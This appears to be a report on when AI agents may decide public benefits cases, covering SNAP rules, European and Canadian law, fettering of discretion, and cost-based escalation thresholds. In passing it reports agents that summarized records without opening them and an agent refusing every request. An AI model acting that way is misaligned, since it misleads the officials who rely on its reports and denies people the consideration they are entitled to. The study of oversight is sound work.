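The framework lets an agent make many decisions, as long as an answerable official can check its work and people still choose between contested policies. Verification can fall short of certainty. If an agent believes the mother's account of the eleven days, an official may have no way to confirm it, but a caseworker who believed her would face the same difficulty. Schmitz and Bryson therefore allow for a range of certainty, which the agency should specify beforehand.

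In *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, Anastasopoulos (2025) proposes a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials without displacing them, and asks which decisions must stay under human control because they involve fairness, equity or rights. Almost every decision to refuse or cut a benefit involves at least one of these, so this criterion would be hard to use for dividing work within a benefits office.

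### The household under each framework

None of these authors considered a case quite like the mother's, so the table applies their criteria by analogy.

| Judgment call | Young and colleagues | Bullock | Goldsmith and Yang | Moral Agency Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hospital stay excuse the late report? | AI supports a caseworker, or decides if caseworkers vary widely | AI, since the excuse is ordinary and a letter confirms it | Caseworker, with AI's help | AI may apply a policy that an official has adopted |
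| Was she too ill to file during the eleven days at home? | AI supports a caseworker, because data are scarce | Unclear, since the question is simple but uncertain | Caseworker, with AI's help | AI may gather evidence and suggest a finding that an official can check |
| Does the week without pay count toward expected income? | AI supports a caseworker, because the right outcome is hard to define | Unclear, for the same reason as the illness | Caseworker, with AI's help | An official decides how to treat unusual weeks, and AI may calculate |
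| Should the office ask for more evidence? | AI, because there are few options | AI | AI may ask, because the office can withdraw a request | AI may ask |
| Should benefits resume from the cutoff or from the late report? | AI supports a caseworker, because the goal is unclear | AI, since the facts are known and there are two options | Caseworker, with AI's help | An official decides, or adopts a policy for AI to apply |

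All four would let an agent ask for more evidence. Even this request can harm the mother, who may have to pay for a doctor's note and go another week without food assistance. An agent that asked everyone for more proof would rarely make an obvious mistake, but it would make benefits harder to get.

The last row shows the sharpest disagreement. Suppose the mother's benefits were worth $100 a week and stopped two weeks before she filed. The choice of date is then worth $200 to her, and the rules allow either date. The choice is neither complex nor uncertain, so Bullock's scheme assigns it to AI. The Moral Agency Framework assigns it to an official because the law left the office a choice that no fact can settle. A more capable agent would not resolve this disagreement, because it isn't about whether AI can do the job.

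The question of the eleven days is almost the reverse. It has an answer, which is uncertain for now, but a doctor's note might reveal it. If the agent obtains the note, a caseworker can check the finding in a minute. The two frameworks that sort by task don't clearly assign this question to a machine or a person, even though the answer could be easy to verify.

Sorting the calls one by one creates another problem, because the answers affect each other. An agent might excuse the late report because the hospital week was exceptional, while a caseworker treats the same week as normal when calculating the mother's income. She would keep her benefits, but nobody would have checked whether the two answers were consistent. Whoever decides the income question needs to see why the agent excused the late report.

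### Do machines suit simple tasks and people hard ones?

*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), a study of British government services, followed earlier literature in assuming that routine tasks are the most suitable for automation, and did not test this. One of the most common tasks it found was checking the accuracy of information people provide. That could mean simply comparing two numbers, or it could require judgment, such as deciding whether to believe that someone was ill for eleven days.

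Evidence from medicine contradicts the idea that people are better suited to uncertain tasks. Nzobonimpa used health care as an example of highly complex and uncertain work. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* described a study in *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

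The system's lead was therefore 47 percentage points on the hardest cases and 33 on the typical ones, the opposite of what Bullock's scheme would lead us to expect. Specialists might have done better than generalists, and a simulated patient is easier to deal with than a frightened one. Still, the system started with incomplete information and had to work out what was missing and choose how to get it, much as a caseworker must when a claimant's documents conflict.

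But each of those cases had a correct diagnosis. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A doctor may be very unsure of a diagnosis that can be verified later. Choosing the date on which the mother's benefits resume is simple, but no later discovery could show that the office chose correctly. Whether someone can check the answer seems to predict AI's accuracy better than the difficulty of the question does.

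An agency can partly check the judgment about expected income. If the mother averages $410 over the next four weeks, the $420 forecast, which leaves out the hospital week, was more accurate than the $315 forecast, which includes it. The agency could make this comparison for thousands of households to find out whether its agent or its caseworkers forecast more accurately. It would not learn how much weight a reasonable official should give to one unusual week, because a sensible forecast can turn out wrong.

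Simple tasks also go wrong when software does them. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the mistake was choosing that arithmetic. The agents in *Read and Ignore* often summarized records without opening them. A task that is simple for the agency may not be simple for the client. Nzobonimpa classifies chatbots and virtual assistants as low-complexity technology, but reports that caregivers found it hard to teach sick and elderly people the basic functions of some devices.

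Officials may also need to do simple tasks to become good at hard ones. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, warns that automating work once done by experienced staff could remove opportunities to develop tacit knowledge. For example, a caseworker who has read few ordinary payslips may not notice when one is odd. This loss of skill is plausible but not yet demonstrated, because the register describes systems and doesn't measure anyone's skills.

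### Accuracy

Many arguments for human judgment are based on the claim that software is less accurate because it misses context, mishandles exceptions or gives inconsistent answers. If accuracy is the only reason to prefer a person, that reason disappears for any task on which an agent makes fewer mistakes. Coglianese and Lai point out in *Assessing Automated Administration* that officials also make errors, individually and in groups, with consequences ranging from minor inefficiency to major tragedy.

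Comparisons of error rates can mislead, because a system can accurately predict the wrong thing. Nzobonimpa describes research by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) on an American health care algorithm that prioritized patients by how much money they had cost, not by how ill they were, and so discriminated against Black patients. An agency that checked only the cost predictions would have missed the problem. This is still a problem of accuracy, since better measurement can expose the error and a better system can correct it. Other reasons for human judgment may remain even if agents make no factual mistakes.

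### Authority

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that accuracy alone can't make administrative decisions legitimate. A state bases its claim to govern on rules and reasons, and automation threatens that claim if it sidelines reasons or obstructs review. Bell (2021) writes in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* that administrative law expects agencies to judge people individually, whereas AI can rely on opaque and unintuitive correlations. For example, an agent might refuse the mother because most people with irregular pay like hers have under-reported their income. Even if the pattern is real, the agency would be refusing her because of what other people did.

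*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022), as summarized in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), offers a philosophical defense of automation based on the same concern for the rule of law. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an official with discretion makes other people depend on his or her arbitrary will. They argue that automation deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law, because it reduces this dependence and the social hierarchy that comes with it. One case that fits their argument is that of a Dutch student who lost a grant because the head of the department saw him arrive by car.

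Their argument is strong for software that applies fixed, published rules, but weaker for an agent that decides what "good cause" means. The mother's case then depends on how a model interprets the phrase, and perhaps on which version the agency is running that month. She is no longer subject to the official's arbitrary power, but she still can't know beforehand what the rule requires of her.

A legislature could answer part of the objection by openly authorizing agents to decide certain questions. Whether existing law permits this varies by country and program. Either way, an agent's authority would come from the law and not from its greater accuracy, just as an applicant's accountant can't approve her benefits even if he knows the rules better than the caseworker.

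Better performance might change public trust in AI agents without changing who has the legal power to decide. A survey by Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2023), which Nzobonimpa cites, found that people considered AI more efficient than officials but less capable of applying equity. That opinion could shift if agents earned a reputation for fairness.

### Answerability

Schmitz and Bryson say that an AI system can't answer for a decision because no penalty reliably deters it. They discuss a rival view from the philosophers Floridi and Sanders (2004), who would hold artificial agents accountable without calling them responsible. Under their view, people could monitor and modify a misbehaving system, disconnect it or delete it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this is like swatting a fly, which may stop the harm but which nobody would describe as holding the fly responsible.

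A more practical reply is that an official can answer for an agent's decisions without making each one, as senior managers already do for thousands of decisions by their staff. This seems right, and it is compatible with the Moral Agency Framework, but the official needs real power over the results. Schmitz and Bryson borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from Elish (2019) for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. A caseworker who must approve 200 of an agent's decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The public can blame the caseworker for signing them, even though the caseworker may not have decided anything.

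Answerability is therefore a reason to have a named official who can inspect the agent's work, change its instructions and correct its decisions, but not by itself a reason to have a person decide every case.

### Conflicts of value

An office may want to be generous to people who have been ill but strict enough that others still report on time. These aims conflict when the office chooses the date from which to restore the mother's benefits. An agent could help by predicting how each policy would affect late reporting, but how much hardship is acceptable to keep reports on time can't be determined by prediction.

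Schmitz and Bryson draw on Zacka to argue that agencies benefit when officials have different moral outlooks, because these correct and complement each other. Such officials are also more likely to question a bad instruction or blow the whistle. Schmitz and Bryson contrast this with Lipsky's point that instructions can't cover every case. Better information processing might eventually solve that problem, but it threatens the variety of outlooks, since a more capable system gives an agency more reason to replace varied people with one model. Vredenburgh has the same worry about uniformity.

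Variation between caseworkers looks less attractive to applicants. Two mothers with identical files may receive amounts $200 apart because one has a more sympathetic caseworker. The legislature or the agency could instead settle the conflict once, in public, and let an agent apply the answer to everyone. Voters could object to a published policy more easily than to the habits of a hundred caseworkers, which are hard to see.

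A public policy is better for conflicts that an agency can foresee. An official could decide that benefits resume from the cutoff date whenever the office accepts an excuse, and applying that policy would take no discretion. But a uniform policy can still produce absurd results, as the Dutch all-or-nothing rule for childcare benefits did. Someone has to notice such results and have the power to depart from the policy, or at least to stop the decision until an official with that power has reviewed it.

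## Where the law requires a human decision

Several legal systems already reserve some decisions for people. SNAP, the US food-assistance program, specifies who may decide a case. German law bases the requirement on whether the decision involves discretion, and Canadian policy bases it on how much harm the decision could do. The American rules are unusually concrete because federal officials have published examples of what a state's software may do on its own.

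### Civil servants in food assistance

Only state civil servants may certify a household for SNAP, which means deciding whether it qualifies and how much it receives. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Program administration and personnel requirements*, states must hire these employees through a merit system, so that jobs depend on qualifications rather than political favor. Volunteers and contractors may not interview applicants or certify them. The rule has a few exceptions, including for disaster victims and households in rural Alaska.

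Federal officials set detailed limits on contractors after earlier failures, according to *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), a toolkit from the Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP. Some states had used private staff for parts of certification. Cases passed through many hands, and many of the staff did not know the program well enough. The federal government lost a lot of money, and applicants suffered. These are reasons to distrust badly organized outsourcing, but they don't settle whether software could do the work.

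The toolkit divides SNAP work into three groups.

| Who may do the work | Examples |
|---|---|
| Contractors, once the state has notified the federal agency | Scanning documents, matching data without contacting the household, telling a household the status of its case |
| Contractors, with federal approval | Screening applicants, helping a household find missing documents, writing down changes it reports |
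| Civil servants only | Interviewing, deciding eligibility, acting on changes that could affect benefits, handling appeals and complaints about a specific case |

For the mother who filed her income report late, a contractor could scan the hospital letter and help her get a doctor's note about the eleven days at home, but only a civil servant could decide that the note was enough. A state that ignores these limits risks losing federal money that helps pay its administrative costs.

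### Bots that need only notice

The Food and Nutrition Service's February 2025 memo, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*, applies similar categories to software. It defines a bot as software that performs specific tasks using structured inputs and "rule-based, non-discretionary logic." A bot may take over work that contractors or the state's existing eligibility system are allowed to do. The state must notify the federal agency, normally 120 days ahead, but does not need its approval.

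In Illinois, households periodically report their circumstances, and a bot processes the reports that show no change. If a report is incomplete or shows a change, the bot creates a task for a civil servant. Kentucky and New Mexico have similar systems.

The bot has nothing to decide when a household reports no change, but the household may have had to make a judgment before filing the report. The mother's pay varies from nothing to $560 a week, so it isn't obvious whether an unusual week counts as a change. If she reports no change, no official will consider the question, and the judgment is left to the person least likely to know the rules.

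Georgia uses virtual agents that talk or write to callers in several languages. They accept changes of address and household membership, then flag the case for a civil servant, who makes any updates that require judgment. If a caller reports that her adult brother has moved in, the agent can record this, but whether he joins her SNAP household depends on whether they buy and prepare food together, which may be unclear. Another Georgia bot fills in renewal applications and marks mismatches with the state's records, but it is not allowed to certify renewals.

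Texas lets a bot begin the process of ending someone's benefits. The bot compares the state's case files with death records from the Bureau of Vital Statistics and the Social Security Administration. When the records match perfectly and the dead person lived alone, the bot updates the case and sends a notice of adverse action, a formal warning that benefits will stop.

The restriction to one-person households matters because if the only member has died, nothing else in the file could make the household eligible. In a larger household, a death changes the number of people and perhaps the income, so someone has to work out what the survivors should receive. Requiring a perfect match helps the bot avoid confusing two people with similar names, but not if the death record is wrong. A living recipient would then have to respond to the notice and prove the mistake.

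Under federal law, the need for a human decision therefore depends on whether the facts in the database settle the outcome, not on whether that outcome hurts the recipient.

### AI that needs approval

States need federal approval before they use AI in SNAP, or any other advanced automation that differs from the listed examples. The requirement also covers tools that flag records for extra review. Under this wording, Michigan's AI case reader needs approval even if state staff make every decision. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Nevada has bought SAS software that assigns risk scores to likely errors, and that West Virginia is installing the same product. Officials in all three states describe these tools as help for caseworkers.

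A state that applies for approval must explain how its system would affect access to the program, the work of civil servants, and privacy. It must show how it will limit bias and monitor accuracy, and how it could audit a single action by the software if a recipient appealed. If the plan conflicts with federal regulations, the state also needs a waiver. If it conflicts with the statute, the state must run a demonstration project, which requires a thorough evaluation and must not add to the program's cost.

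The memo treats AI as riskier than fixed rules, but past failures make that questionable. Robodebt's income averaging applied fixed rules to structured data, so it would fit the memo's definition of a bot. The memo requires bots to comply with existing law, and Robodebt did not comply. But a state that misreads the law can sincerely report that its bot complies, and federal officials would not have to approve the bot before it reached every household in the state.

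Engstrom (2024) argues in *The Automated State* that legal definitions targeting sophisticated machine learning miss older, simpler tools that can do serious harm, while broader definitions cover nearly everything a modern government does. Engstrom expects courts to settle most disputes about government AI under ordinary administrative law, because legislatures are unlikely to pass many new laws on it.

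### Changes to the SNAP rule in 2026

Most of the pressure to relax the requirement to use civil servants has come from people who want to hire contractors. In June 2024, the federal Office of Personnel Management limited agencies that run federally funded programs to state and local government staff, according to North Carolina's health and human services department (NCDHHS). In March 2025, the office withdrew that limit and advised that states could choose how to staff a program unless a statute or regulation required a specific method.

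SNAP has such a requirement. In the Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a memo dated May 14, the agency announced that it was reviewing how the new advice fits with SNAP's own statute. Until it finishes, states may apply for demonstration projects in which people outside the merit system certify households. The memo therefore opened a way to get an exception and left the rule in place. The regulation still contained the rule on July 9. (The agency itself changed its name on June 1, to the Food and Nutrition Administration.)

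The May memo concerns human staff and does not mention AI. It could still affect bots indirectly, because the 2025 memo lets them do work that contractors may do. If contractors could certify households, a state might argue that bots could too. That argument would not cover decisions such as good cause, since bots must follow non-discretionary logic, but a state might use it to automate simple approvals.

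Congress has considered a wider exception. On April 30, the House of Representatives passed a farm bill, the law that funds SNAP, by 224 votes to 200. APHSA's *2026 Proposed Farm Bill* (2026), a summary by the association of state human services agencies, explains that states could use contractors for certification during emergencies, staff shortages or surges in applications, or whenever their payment error rate was 6 percent or higher. The national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, and Blake cites a Brookings estimate that 35 states could have to share the cost of benefits because of their error rates. If the exception applied in about that many states, it would cover most of the country.

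In June, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced a separate bill with a similar purpose. *Ricketts Introduces Bill to Improve SNAP Efficiency* (2026) argues that limited-term contractors would help states clear backlogs. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organization that opposed the House bill, had argued in April that outsourcing eligibility decisions itself leads to backlogs and improper payments. It attributed delays mainly to underfunding and staff turnover.

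House and Senate negotiators released a compromise farm bill on December 6. It would delay the states' share of SNAP benefit costs until fiscal year 2030, according to *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026). The delay would temporarily ease the financial pressure on states to cut payment errors. *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years* (Henderson, 2026) noted the next day that both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. It was unclear from early news coverage whether the compromise kept the House's staffing exception.

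### Germany: no full automation of discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an agency to leave a decision entirely to a machine only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of judgment."

German lawyers use "discretion" and "margin of judgment" narrowly. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to waive a repayment. An agency has a margin of judgment when courts largely accept its assessment of whether a condition is met, as they do with state exam grades. Most vague legal terms don't create such a margin, because courts decide for themselves what the terms mean and whether the agency applied them correctly.

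The German distinction depends on whether the agency or a court has the last word, not on how difficult the question is, and this leads to an odd result in the mother's case. Read literally, section 35a would stop software from choosing when her benefits resume, because the rules give the office that choice. It might not stop software from deciding whether she had good cause, if a legal provision permitted the automation, because a court could review that question in full. Yet good cause is probably harder for software to get right.

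Section 35a also doesn't cover social benefits or taxes, which have their own procedural codes. For social benefits, section 31a of the Social Code's tenth book allows full automation if nothing about the case gives a reason for an official to handle it. The agency must also take into account important facts that a person supplies but the automated process would not pick up, such as those in the mother's hospital letter. An office that used only fixed data fields would need a way to notice the letter and send it to an official.

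These provisions apply only to fully automated decisions, so they do not cover cases where an official approves what the software proposes, however brief the review.

### Finland: rules that people write in advance

Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. The parliamentary ombudsman's office had earlier criticized the tax administration for automating decisions without a clear basis in law.

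A Finnish agency may automate a case if it has assessed beforehand that nothing in the case requires individual consideration. If part of a case does require it, the agency may still automate the decision once an official has dealt with that part. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, so a system that learns its own criteria can't make the decision. In general, the person affected must be able to ask an official to reconsider the result.

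The second option would suit the mother's case well. An official could decide that she had good cause and that the hospital week should not count, and the software could then calculate her benefit and issue the decision. An AI agent could not decide what good cause meant, because nobody would have written a rule defining it beforehand.

The Finnish approach gives agencies a lot of influence over which cases count as routine. An agency could decide that a late report needs individual consideration only if a hospital letter covers the whole delay. Its software would then reject the mother without an official considering the eleven days. The law would require people to write that rule and take responsibility for it, but the rule could still be a bad one.

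### The European Union: automated decisions and oversight

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone food assistance would clearly have such an effect. The most important exception for public agencies allows a member state to authorize these automated decisions by law, with suitable safeguards. Article 22 therefore allows a benefits agency covered by such a law to automate even a decision that requires discretion.

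For years it was unclear whether Article 22 applied when a machine produced a score and a person made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, both companies could have attributed the decision to a person at the bank, and the applicant would have lost the article's protection.

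The ruling concerned a private contract, but the reasoning could extend to benefits. If caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a high risk score, a court could treat the score as the decision even though an official signs each refusal. The result should differ if the score only prompts a caseworker to read the payslips again. To tell whether Article 22 applies, an agency therefore needs to know how its staff use the scores, which an organizational chart doesn't show. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to state more clearly when automated decisions are allowed.

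The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must build such a system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

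None of this requires a person to decide each benefits case. If other laws permit the automation, an agency could let an AI agent decide thousands of cases while trained staff monitor it and intervene. That kind of oversight may not be effective, even where it is legal.

The act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as benefits, they would start by December 2, 2027, at the latest, so an agency's deadline depends on the amended text. Systems intended for public authorities and already in use before the start date must comply by August 2030.

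The act also has the gap that Engstrom describes. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a system like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. But Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any solely automated decision, however simple the software.

### Canada: more human involvement as the stakes rise

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. A department completes a questionnaire about its planned system, and the score places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with minor, easily reversed impacts, and level IV covers those with very serious, irreversible impacts. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must be involved at specific points and a person must make the final decision.

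The questionnaire takes account of whether a system replaces human judgment, but a decision doesn't require a human just because it involves discretion. Software might be allowed to choose a date worth $200 to the mother, because the amount is small and the office can correct it later. Cutting her off altogether could rank at a higher level. But a department assigns the level to a whole system before it knows who will apply, and the same missed payment would be a minor problem for one household and could mean eviction for another.

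The table shows whether software alone could choose the date the mother's benefits resume under each rule. The foreign rules apply by analogy, since she lives in the United States.

| Rule | What determines whether a person must decide | Could software alone choose the date? |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP | Whether the work is reserved for civil servants | No, unless the state gets an exception |
| Germany, section 35a | Whether there is discretion or a margin of judgment | No |
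| Germany, social benefits | Whether the case gives a reason for an official to handle it | Only if nothing about the case calls for an official |
| Finland | Whether the case needs individual consideration | No, but it could issue the decision after an official has made the choice |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a law authorizes the automated decision | Yes, with such a law and suitable safeguards |
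| AI Act | No rule for individual benefits decisions; people must be able to oversee the system | Yes, if other laws permit it |
| Canada's directive | How serious and lasting the impact is | Yes at levels I and II, no at levels III and IV |

### The rule against fettering discretion

Canada's directive leaves in place an older rule that courts developed in Britain, Canada, Australia and other common-law countries. When a law gives an official a choice, the official must make that choice in each case. An official who refuses to consider anything but a fixed policy "fetters" their discretion, and a court can set the decision aside.

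Officials may still have policies. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a British case reported in 1971, a ministry could pay grants toward new equipment but had a policy of not funding items costing less than £25. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the ministry refused to contribute. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted the policy because the ministry was still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

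A program could apply the same £25 limit, but the company would then have nobody to persuade. A fixed algorithm may therefore break the rule because, although the limit itself was lawful, the program has no way to depart from it. The same code might be acceptable if an official read the company's arguments and could override the software.

McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, applies the Canadian version of the rule to algorithms. Fettering does not arise where the law leaves nothing to decide. In Vancouver, a dog owner who supplies the required information and pays the fee gets a license, and a computer could issue it. The city also has special rules for dogs with a known tendency to attack without provocation, and identifying those dogs takes judgment. McCann argues that legislatures often grant such discretion deliberately, because they know they can't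 foresee every case. An agency that replaces it with a fixed rule removes discretion the legislature wanted people to have.

He does not object to algorithms as tools. In his invented example, an animal shelter uses software to read adoption forms and recommend whether to approve each applicant. An employee looks at the points the software highlighted, reads the rest of the form for anything that suggests a different answer, and finds nothing. The employee follows the recommendation but has still exercised discretion.

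The arrangement depends on the employee being free to disagree. McCann draws a parallel with Canadian cases about tribunals whose members discussed difficult cases with colleagues to keep their decisions consistent. Courts allowed the discussions but limited the pressure they could create. A tribunal could not make them compulsory or take attendance, and the members who had heard the case had to decide it. In *Tremblay*, the Supreme Court of Canada objected to a procedure that sought a consensus among "persons not responsible for deciding the case."

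McCann concludes that an agency should not force officials to use an algorithm unless the legislature has told it to. The agency also should not set a workload that officials can manage only by relying on the algorithm. By the same reasoning, a caseworker's discretion may be fettered when the caseworker has only two minutes to approve each of an AI agent's decisions, even if the agency's manual encourages disagreement.

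### Would an agent that weighs each case escape the objection?

An AI agent could meet the test in *British Oxygen* more easily than older software could. An agency could tell the agent to refuse grants for items under £25 unless the applicant gives a good reason, and the agent could read the reason and respond to it, which is closer to what the ministry's officials did than to applying a fixed rule.

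McCann argues that an algorithm can't exercise discretion even if its results vary. If it follows fixed instructions, it fetters discretion, and if it adds randomness, it decides arbitrarily. People who exercise discretion reconsider their criteria as they go, whereas an algorithm stays within boundaries that someone set before the case arrived. He also sees discretion as a personal commitment to the decision and its effects on someone's life, which a machine doesn't make.

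His article appeared in January 2023, and the first part of this argument is weaker against current agents. A system can compute its answers in a fixed way and still respond to unanticipated reasons, so a deterministic system is not necessarily rigid in the sense that matters to a court. McCann notes that courts sometimes ask whether anything a person submitted could have changed the result. An agency could test this by giving its agent a strong new argument for an exception in a sample of real cases. If the agent never departs from the guideline, it is as rigid as the line of code. If it departs when it should, rigidity alone is a weak ground for a charge of fettering.

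But a flexible agent may still lack the authority to decide. The legislature gave the choice to a particular official or agency, and McCann notes that delegating a decision generally requires a basis in statute. Courts may not even recognize the agent's conclusion as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. An official had entered information into a template without checking the letter it produced. In 2018, two of the three judges held that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. The third judge dissented, saying the law had to adapt to automation.

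The case involved a template, not an agent that had weighed anything, so a future court might distinguish it. A legislature can also remove the doubt by statute. Australia's social security law allows computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the department head's own. Such a law gives a program authority to decide, but doesn't ensure that it can take account of a person's arguments. Robodebt ran under that law, and its income averaging was still illegal. To answer the objections that courts have raised so far, an agent would need statutory authority and would also have to avoid rigidity, which it could do by considering each case on its merits.

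McCann's point about commitment would remain an argument for having people make such decisions, but a legislature that disagreed could authorize an agent anyway.

### Does a ban encourage lawmakers to abolish discretion?

Under a law like section 35a, a government that wants to automate a discretionary decision has to either keep paying officials to make it or ask the legislature to replace "may" with "must." Suppose a statute required benefits to resume from the date of the late report in every case. The ban would no longer apply because officials would have no discretion, so the agency could legally automate the decision, and the mother would lose $200 that an official might have let her keep.

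In that situation, she might be better off with an agent that could consider the hospital stay. This is the best argument against reserving all discretion for people, because the realistic alternative to an agent may be a fixed rule rather than a thoughtful caseworker.

There is little evidence, however, that bans on machine discretion lead legislatures to remove discretion from the law. The Netherlands removed it from its traffic-fine and student-grant laws long before anyone proposed such a ban, and Denmark drafts its laws so that agencies can automate them. Cheaper administration seems to have been reason enough in both countries. A ban may add to the pressure for fixed rules, but lifting it would not remove that pressure, since a fixed rule is also easier to test and defend in court than an agent's judgment.

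Abolishing discretion openly has some advantages, because legislators have to vote on the new rule and the public can read it. If an agency keeps the word "may" but its agent refuses every request, nobody receives the individual consideration that the law provides for. McCann describes the choice between fixed rules and discretion as political, because rules offer certainty and stability while discretion allows fairer results in unusual cases.

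Finland's second option reduces the pressure to choose between the two. The law can keep the choice of date, an official can make that choice for the mother, and software can do the rest. This saves less money than full automation because the agency has to identify the cases that need an official, and each one still takes some of that official's time.

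## How an agent can tell when to escalate

Finnish law lets software finish a case once an official has made the judgment calls in it, but those calls first have to be identified, and an AI agent handling the case may have to do this itself. Escalation means passing a case, or a single judgment call, to a human official before it takes effect. An escalation trigger is the condition that makes the agent do so. An agent that escalates too little sends out wrongful denials that no official has read, but escalating everything saves no work.

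### Six kinds of trigger

An agency can use several triggers at once, because each misses different cases.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Listed case types, such as every late report | Problems that designers foresaw | Unforeseen problems, and hard cases that look ordinary |
| Low confidence | Cases in which the agent's own estimate signals doubt | Confident mistakes |
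| High or irreversible stakes | Decisions that would do serious harm if wrong | Small errors repeated across thousands of households |
| A situation the policy does not cover | New circumstances | Cases in which the agent stretches an old rule to fit |
| A request by the person | Errors that the person can see | People who don't know they can ask |
| Random sampling | Errors of any kind, including ones nobody expected | Most individual errors, because the sample is small |

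A list of case types is the easiest escalation trigger to publish and check. The SNAP bots that pass changed reports to staff work this way, without any AI. But if the list includes only late reports with a hospital letter, the mother's file goes to a caseworker, while the file of a neighbor who filed late because of nursing a sick parent may not.

Designers can also define high stakes in advance. Conventional software can hold every decision that would end a household's benefits until a caseworker has seen it. This is safer than relying on the agent to be more careful when the stakes are high. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models simulated tasks that they should have declined or queried. The models declined or queried 63 percent of the tasks that would change something, such as by sending an email, and 62 percent of those that would only produce a report.

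An agent can escalate when the person whose case it is asks for a human. That person knows most about the case, but the agency still has to decide how readily to grant the request. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) tracks a customer's requests for a human and uses fixed rules to decide whether to transfer the conversation. The record resets when the subject changes. With a similar reset in a benefits office, the mother might have to start again if she asked for a person about her illness and then about her income. Escalating on request also doesn't help people who can't find out how to ask, like the Robodebt recipients whose letters left out the compliance division's telephone number.

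Random sampling helps an agency measure its agent's errors more than it helps the people affected by them. Suppose an agent makes 50,000 decisions a year, 1 percent of them are wrong, and caseworkers check a random 2 percent. They will find about 10 of the 500 errors. That may be enough to reveal a pattern, but the households affected by the other 490 get no help unless the agency searches for them. Sampling is still essential because the other triggers send caseworkers only the cases that looked doubtful. Without a sample of the rest, the agency can't learn how often the agent is wrong when it decides alone.

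### When a review is worth its cost

A confidence trigger needs a threshold, and the standard way to set one comes from C. K. Chow, whose papers of 1957 and 1970 dealt with machines that recognize characters and may reject one instead of guessing. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out Chow's rule, which compares the machine's chance of error with how bad a rejection is relative to an error. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the machine should reject whenever it is at least 10 percent likely to be wrong.

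The escalation rule needs two changes for benefits cases. It should give more weight to a wrongful denial than to a wrongful grant, because a wrongful denial usually does more harm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a general form of the rule in which different mistakes have different losses. The rule should also account for the chance that the official who reviews the case is wrong. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, does this for an AI model that hands its work to a stronger one, and the same calculation works when an agent hands a case to a caseworker.

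Let q be the agent's chance of error, L the loss from a wrong decision, r the cost of a review and h the reviewer's chance of error. If the agent decides alone, the expected loss is q × L. If it escalates, the agency pays for the review and still risks the reviewer's mistake, so the expected loss is r + h × L. The agent should therefore escalate when

q × L > r + h × L

or, dividing both sides by L, when

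q > h + r / L.

Take invented figures. A review costs $40, counting the caseworker's time and the applicant's wait, and caseworkers are wrong 5 percent of the time. A wrongful denial does $1,500 of harm, and a wrongful grant costs $300. The thresholds are then:

Proposed denial: 5% + 40 / 1,500 = 7.7%

Proposed grant: 5% + 40 / 300 = 18.3%

If the agent proposes to refuse the mother and is 10 percent likely to be wrong, refusing her has an expected loss of $150 and a review has an expected loss of $40 + $75 = $115, so the agent should escalate. If it proposes to pay her and is again 10 percent likely to be wrong, paying has an expected loss of $30 and a review has an expected loss of $55, so it should pay.

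The threshold depends heavily on how often caseworkers make mistakes. If they never made any, the threshold for a denial would be only 2.7 percent. The more they make, the fewer cases are worth sending to them.

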